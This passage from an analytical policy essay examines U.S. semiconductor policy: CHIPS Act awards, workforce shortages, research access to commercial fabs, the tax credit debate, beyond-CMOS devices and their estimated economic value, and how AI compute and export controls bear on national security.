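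Labour shortages did delay other projects, but the earliest shortage was of workers to build and equip the fabs. TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked workers who could install the equipment. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, also describe shortages of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. The network's matching exercise covered the skills needed in a working fab, so it could not have revealed these construction shortages.

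For permanent jobs, engineers may be harder to find than operators. Karsten and Koslosky examined 3,441 job advertisements from January 2023 to April 2025 and found that engineers were the largest group, followed by technicians. Engineers new to the industry typically need another one to two years of training. According to an analysis reported in the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short*, the industry will need about 189,000 more workers from 2026 to 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians. Many engineers will move across the country for a job, so counting local skills is less useful for them.

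The CHIPS office gave 13 of the 19 companies with final awards a total of $293 million for training, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about 1% of the value of the grants, and nobody has yet shown how well the training programmes work.

### Getting researchers into commercial fabs

The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment was also concerned about researchers' access to commercial fabs. A university laboratory can often show that a new device works, but turning it into a product means making it with a commercial process. The network's researchers examined about 3,500 papers published in the *Journal of Solid State Circuits* from 2012 to 2022, recording by hand the type of institution, the technology used and the kind of collaboration. Between 2017 and 2022, the American share of papers that used advanced production technology fell significantly. The network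 concluded that researchers abroad, especially in China, were getting better access to commercial fabs.

The evidence is useful but not conclusive. The American share could fall just because other countries published more, and one journal cannot represent the whole field. A survey of researchers whom fabs had turned away would be a more direct test.

The network proposed requiring companies that took federal money for leading-edge fabs to offer American researchers more multi-project wafer runs, in which several designs share a wafer. If a production run cost $2 million, for example, one university group could hardly afford it, but 20 groups sharing the wafer would pay $100,000 each. The network did not say how many runs a company should offer or at what price. When fabs are full, as many were in 2026, research runs take capacity from commercial customers, so companies would have good reason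 to offer as little as the rule allowed.

This proposal was also part of an argument about the NSTC, the planned national centre for chip research. One option was a single prototyping facility with processes close to those of a commercial fab. It could help turn a device into a product, but would be expensive and could support only a few technologies.

University facilities cost less than the single facility, and several of them could specialise in different materials, test more ideas and train students in more parts of the country, but they probably could not run a full commercial process. The network therefore suggested, as an alternative, that the government could upgrade university laboratories and rely on the subsidised companies for commercial production runs. It thought this option particularly attractive because the first new kinds of device will probably go into products alongside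 ordinary CMOS circuits, which commercial fabs already make.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion intended for Natcast, the non-profit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center, and said the Biden administration had set up Natcast unlawfully. That makes the cheaper option, a programme spread across universities and companies, look better, because it would have depended less on one organisation. Fuchs does not appear to have commented publicly on the decision. The Congressional Research Service does not mention a general requirement for research access in its July 2026 account of the factory awards, although individual contracts might include one.

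### What the CHIPS office bought

By the end of January 2025 the office had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans. About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips, 20% for leading-edge memory, and only 10% for current-generation and mature chips. Khan told Stratechery that the biggest debates over the portfolio were about how much to reserve for older chips. The four largest applicants alone had asked for more than the whole $39 billion.

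Khan and his colleagues expected companies to propose large new mature-node fabs, but few did. A new fab would have to compete with old, paid-off ones and with subsidised plants in China. The office had told applicants to expect grants of about 5% to 15% of project costs, on top of the tax credit. According to Kim, some companies would have needed 60% or 70% to break even.

The office instead helped companies modernise existing plants, including a GlobalFoundries site in Vermont. Khan thinks this probably gives the country enough capacity for critical uses, but not a large share of the world market. Modernising was sensible, and much cheaper than building new fabs that might lose money. But if the results on optoelectronics apply here, automating old plants could remove some of their middle-skilled jobs.

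Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but no final award on the public record by June 2026. They include Bosch, Microchip and Analog Devices, which supply carmakers and industry. Together they stood to receive about $1.6 billion, compared with up to $11.6 billion in grants and loans for TSMC. These small awards may matter more than another leading-edge fab to the buyers Fuchs worries about most.

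The large projects have had mixed results, as the Congressional Research Service's account shows:

| Project | First planned opening | Later schedule | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers to install equipment |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain federal funding; then demand for AI chips |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
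| Micron, New York | 2028 | Late 2030 | Labour and supply shortages; environmental review |

Kim's recollections also support Fuchs's argument that government lacks the people to analyse technology across departments. In 2015, as he understood it, only two civilian officials worked solely on the commercial chip industry. Whole teams later worked on it, but he saw no formal system to coordinate them. Export-control officials would email the CHIPS office with technical questions about memory chips. By the time Kim was interviewed in 2025, the new administration had cut the CHIPS staff heavily.

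President Trump called for the repeal of the Act in March 2025 and said tariffs were a better way to attract factories. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that federal funding should be 4% or less of a project's value. TSMC and Micron got below that level by announcing more investment of their own. The lower federal share is a better deal for taxpayers only if the companies would not have invested the extra money anyway. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced.

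Intel's award changed the most. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in return for 9.9% of the company. Some analysts saw the beginnings of a national champion, while others feared political interference and favouritism. The public could now profit if Intel recovers, but the deal also freed Intel from the milestones in its original award, which had tied payments to progress on its factories. A later administration could bargain away the network's proposed research-access conditions in the same way. Fuchs does not appear to have commented publicly on the Intel stake.

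### The tax credit and the case against subsidies

The biggest decision left for Congress is whether to renew the 35% tax credit, which closes to new projects at the end of 2026. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the credit to last until 2032 because choosing a site, getting permits and building a fab take years. The industry points to more than $825 billion in private investment announced since the Act passed, but announced projects may not be completed, and some would have gone ahead without help.

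Critics doubt that the industry still needs the money. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that Congress should let the credit expire because it subsidises data centres and the AI boom. TSMC's experience gives this some support. The company brought forward its second Arizona fab because customers wanted AI chips, and in early December 2026 it broke ground on another expansion there, which the White House celebrated in *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026).

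However, strong demand for chips does not guarantee that companies will make them in America, where building a fab costs more and takes longer. The prospect of subsidies also appears to have changed what companies did. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that chip firms began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the legislation. Other companies seem to have delayed projects while waiting for awards, so the promise of money may have slowed some construction as well as encouraging it.

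The case for public money is stronger for mature chips, where private investors have less reason to build. But the present credit is a poorly targeted way to help them. It pays the same rate for a fab that makes AI processors as for one that makes brake controllers, and few companies proposed new mature-node fabs even when they could combine it with a grant. Kim suggests varying the rate according to what the chips are for, and giving a credit to customers who buy from American fabs. His idea is close to Fuchs's approach, because Congress would have to decide which uses matter most and how much they are worth.

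## Next-generation chips, AI and national security

Factory subsidies and tax credits mostly pay for technology that companies already know how to make. Fuchs also wants public money for devices that do not yet work outside the laboratory. In her 2022 Senate testimony, she argued that the country that leads in these devices will lead in computing and artificial intelligence (AI). She had made the same case in a 2018 paper with Hassan Khan and David Hounshell, a historian of technology at Carnegie Mellon.

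### Why Moore's law is slowing

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip of a given size and cost doubles about every two years. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate either lets current flow through a silicon channel or stops it. Almost all computing chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, which pairs two opposite kinds of transistor so that a circuit draws little power when it is not switching. For about three decades, engineers could shrink transistors and lower their voltage at the same time. The smaller transistors switched faster, and the chips did not get much hotter.

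This stopped working in the mid-2000s. In a very short channel, the gate controls the current less well, and some leaks through even when the switch is off. The extra heat kept chipmakers from raising speeds as they had before. In *Scaling Moore's Wall*, a dissertation that Fuchs and Hounshell supervised, Khan (2017) describes how manufacturers hastily turned to chips with several processor cores. More cores help only if programmers can split a task into parts that run at the same time, which is often difficult.

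The cost per transistor followed Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to 2012 and then began to level off, although transistors continued to shrink, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025). One reason was the late arrival of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Without it, fabs had to print their finest layers in several passes. In 2016 Intel effectively conceded that its cycle for shrinking transistors had lengthened from two years to three.

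Chips are still improving, however. Grebe (2026) testified to Congress for Intel that the company makes "1.8-nanometer-class" chips in high volume in Arizona and Oregon. Their gates surround the channel, which gives better control of the current. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel accepts that shrinking is near its physical limits but considers fears of stagnant computing power premature. Khan recounts that experts have periodically announced the end of progress in silicon since the 1960s and were wrong for decades.

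### What might come after the silicon switch

Beyond-CMOS devices are experimental devices that would replace or supplement CMOS transistors. One example is the carbon nanotube transistor, in which current flows through tiny tubes of carbon instead of silicon. The tubes are so thin that the gate can control the current well even when the channel is very short. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, a 2025 review, adds that manufacturers could deposit the tubes below 400°C. A fab could then build a layer of nanotube transistors on top of a finished silicon circuit without damaging it.

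The tunnel transistor is a less encouraging example. Its electrons pass through an energy barrier by a quantum effect called tunnelling, instead of climbing over it. Simulations suggested that it would be faster and more efficient than CMOS, and researchers once considered it a leading candidate. But according to experts interviewed for the NNCTA in *Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment* (Morgan, 2023), real devices improved on CMOS only slightly, because tunnelling is very sensitive to small variations in the material.

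The same experts broadly agreed that no drop-in replacement for CMOS was likely within ten years, though a few thought one was plausible after that. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2013) had suggested that future chips would still consist mostly of CMOS, with a few new devices in specialised roles.

### Why companies stopped looking together

Khan's dissertation explains why chipmakers did not find a successor themselves. In the early 1980s, as large companies cut back their central laboratories, the industry set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation to pay for university research. Computer makers such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard joined early. Smaller transistors improved processors and memory, so makers and buyers of chips had good reason to share the cost. In 2005 the industry started the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to look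 for a new switch.

By then the common interest was weakening. Fewer companies could afford to make chips at the newest node, so fewer benefited from research on it. Many firms that only design chips never joined the corporation. Some large customers found another way to get better performance. Google designed its own machine learning chip and claimed a hundredfold improvement on some measures over chips it could buy, despite using an older manufacturing process. In 2015, the manufacturing consortium SEMATECH stopped operating independently and the industry ended its common technology roadmap.

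Neither investors nor government filled the gap. Venture capitalists funded 36 semiconductor firms from 2007 to 2011, fewer than they funded in 2003 alone. DARPA moved money toward quantum computing. The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative had about $20 million a year. By 2017, nobody had found a successor to CMOS.

Khan recommended that government support many approaches in parallel and bring in chip designers, equipment makers and software firms. His account of the lost common interest is convincing, but Google's chip may be a reason to worry less. If specialised designs can deliver such large gains on old processes, companies can keep improving their computers for some time without a new device.

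### The NNCTA's trillion-dollar estimate

Other scholars in Fuchs's National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA) tried to estimate the value of this research. They reported that past improvements in chips were worth $600 billion to $1 trillion a year to the American economy. They estimated that a new device would cost about $100 million to demonstrate and $1 billion to scale up, and recommended more money for a large portfolio of devices than the CHIPS Act provided.

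The benefit figure is the present value of everything that one year's improvements will ever yield. Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues (2023), in *Semiconductors after Moore's Law*, estimate that a year of innovation in chips and hardware design raises productivity by $20 billion to $40 billion at first, and by another $8 billion to $16 billion later as the improvements spread to other uses. These gains are permanent, so they accumulate.

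For illustration, suppose the two gains total $28 billion to $56 billion a year. At a 5% discount rate, a permanent gain is worth 20 times its annual value, so these would be worth $560 billion to $1.12 trillion, which is close to the published range. At 7%, they would be worth $400 billion to $800 billion.

To value devices that do not exist yet, Thompson and colleagues first estimated how much of the growth in each sector of the economy came from semiconductors. They then used data on past processors to estimate what buyers would pay for more speed, lower power use or more transistors. Combining these estimates let them convert a technical improvement into an economic gain. They applied the resulting values to an industry roadmap's projections for new devices and simulated millions of investment portfolios under different odds of success.

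A hundredfold gain in speed alone was estimated to be worth more than $1 trillion, compared with about $400 billion for the same gain in energy efficiency and about $100 billion for density. A device with all three gains would be worth around $10 trillion, more than six times the sum of their separate values, because the improvements reinforce one another.

The cost figures are less well supported because they come from Morgan's interviews with seven experts, which he called preliminary and meant mainly to demonstrate the method. More than one expert assessed the nanotube transistor and two other devices, but the interviews did not fully cover the rest of the dozen on the list.

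The network's chapter also describes the stages inconsistently. It says that $100 million would bring a device to about level 5 or 6 on the standard scale of technology readiness, but that $1 billion would bring it to "readiness stage 5". Read literally, the larger sum buys no extra progress. Morgan's paper uses his own model of development, in which $100 million gets a device to stage 4, where it works together with an older CMOS process. "Stage 5" is probably the next step in that model, and the $1 billion would pay for showing that the device is commercially viable. Several of his experts thought the model too simple.

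Neither sum would pay for mass production. A leading-edge fab alone costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*.

### Would a portfolio pay off?

The potential benefits are so large that even unlikely projects can look worthwhile. A hypothetical $1 billion project with a $1 trillion payoff would break even at a 0.1% chance of success, because 0.1% of $1 trillion is $1 billion.

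If the government funded ten such projects, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all ten would fail would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one success for $10 billion. That sum would take nearly all of the $11 billion that the CHIPS Act gave Commerce for research, most of which had other purposes. The network thought the Act could bring only one or two devices this far without private money.

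In practice, the projects would share many obstacles. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that commercial fabs will accept new materials, and each project has a 25% chance of success if they do. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 19%. With a payoff of $1 trillion, the portfolio would still be a very good investment, but it might be better to spend some of the money on the shared obstacle, for example by improving researchers' access to commercial fabs.

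The size of the payoff is more doubtful. The roadmap covers 14 categories of device but has numerical estimates for only eight. Thompson and colleagues' error bars reflect uncertainty in their economics but not in the technical predictions, which can be far off, as they were for the tunnel transistor. If a success were worth $50 billion instead of $1 trillion, and a second success added nothing, the portfolio with shared obstacles would return slightly less than its cost on average. The case for funding research would still hold if the benefits were overstated tenfold, but a much larger error combined with shared risks could overturn it.

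Some of the gains would also go abroad, and Americans would benefit from foreign research. Most of the estimated benefit comes from using better chips, which American companies could buy from a foreign maker. If another country would have developed the same device three years later, the benefit of American funding is having it three years sooner, along with any profit or military advantage from being first. The network says a year's delay costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a three-year gain would justify a substantial programme. But the United States could get most of the economic benefit without beating China. The network did not estimate what leadership would be worth to national security.

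### How much AI depends on new devices

AI has advanced without a successor to CMOS. Khan observed in 2017 that machine learning and computer vision were advancing far faster than the chips they ran on. He said such fields might become less dependent on advances in chip manufacturing, though he thought they still needed better hardware to some extent.

Since then, AI companies have obtained much more computing power from existing chip technology. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of this growth comes from buying more chips rather than from improvements in each chip. In November, Epoch's Jason Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI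 agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

Better algorithms have mattered even more. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits them with most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that most of the models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his emphasis on algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test new ones.

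Computing power is also scarce. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A more efficient switch would therefore be very valuable, but it would not solve every hardware problem. Thompson and colleagues' estimates cover processors but not memory, which AI systems also need in large amounts.

Fuchs is right that hardware matters to AI, but her claim about new devices is too strong for the near future. For now, a country's computing power depends on how many advanced CMOS chips it can make or buy. If Morgan's experts are right, new devices will not replace those chips before about 2033, and another country could take the lead in AI well before then. If AI systems come to do much of the research on materials and devices, the country that leads in AI may also be the first to find a successor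 to CMOS.

### Has China closed the computing gap?

The network wrote in 2023 that China had "largely closed the advanced computing gap" with the United States and was publishing more on beyond-CMOS devices. It did not define the gap. Later evidence suggests that the gap remains large, at least for AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

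These figures show where the chips are, but their users may be in another country. Chinese laboratories have rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

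Smuggling is another sign of dependence. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. A company that could buy equally good chips at home would have little reason to take that risk.

China's lead in publications could help it later, but a large number of papers does not show that anyone can manufacture the devices. Fuchs does not appear to have commented publicly on the November rule.

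### Three security problems

Arguments about chips and national security often combine three problems that need different policies.

One issue is the supply of today's AI chips. The United States wants enough for itself and wants to limit China's access, so its main tools are leading-edge fabs and export controls. Fuchs's work only partly addresses this issue, mainly through the NNCTA's study of whether new fabs can find workers. Her research does not show how well export controls work.

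Wessner told Congress in April 2026 that the armed forces rely on chips for communications, navigation and targeting. Many of these are mature-node chips, and a military that runs short of one cannot replace it with an AI processor. Fuchs addresses this problem in her work with Berger, Khan and Schrank on chips that have no substitutes.

The remaining problem is who will lead in future devices. The 2018 paper and the NNCTA's economic study are about this, and their case for more research is strong. But a new device could not help an AI company or a weapons maker for years.

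Wessner cites a March 2026 analysis that found export controls have spurred China's effort to make its own chips. The controls may therefore protect the American lead in AI for now while strengthening a future competitor. Fuchs's proposed assessment body would be well placed to study this trade-off.
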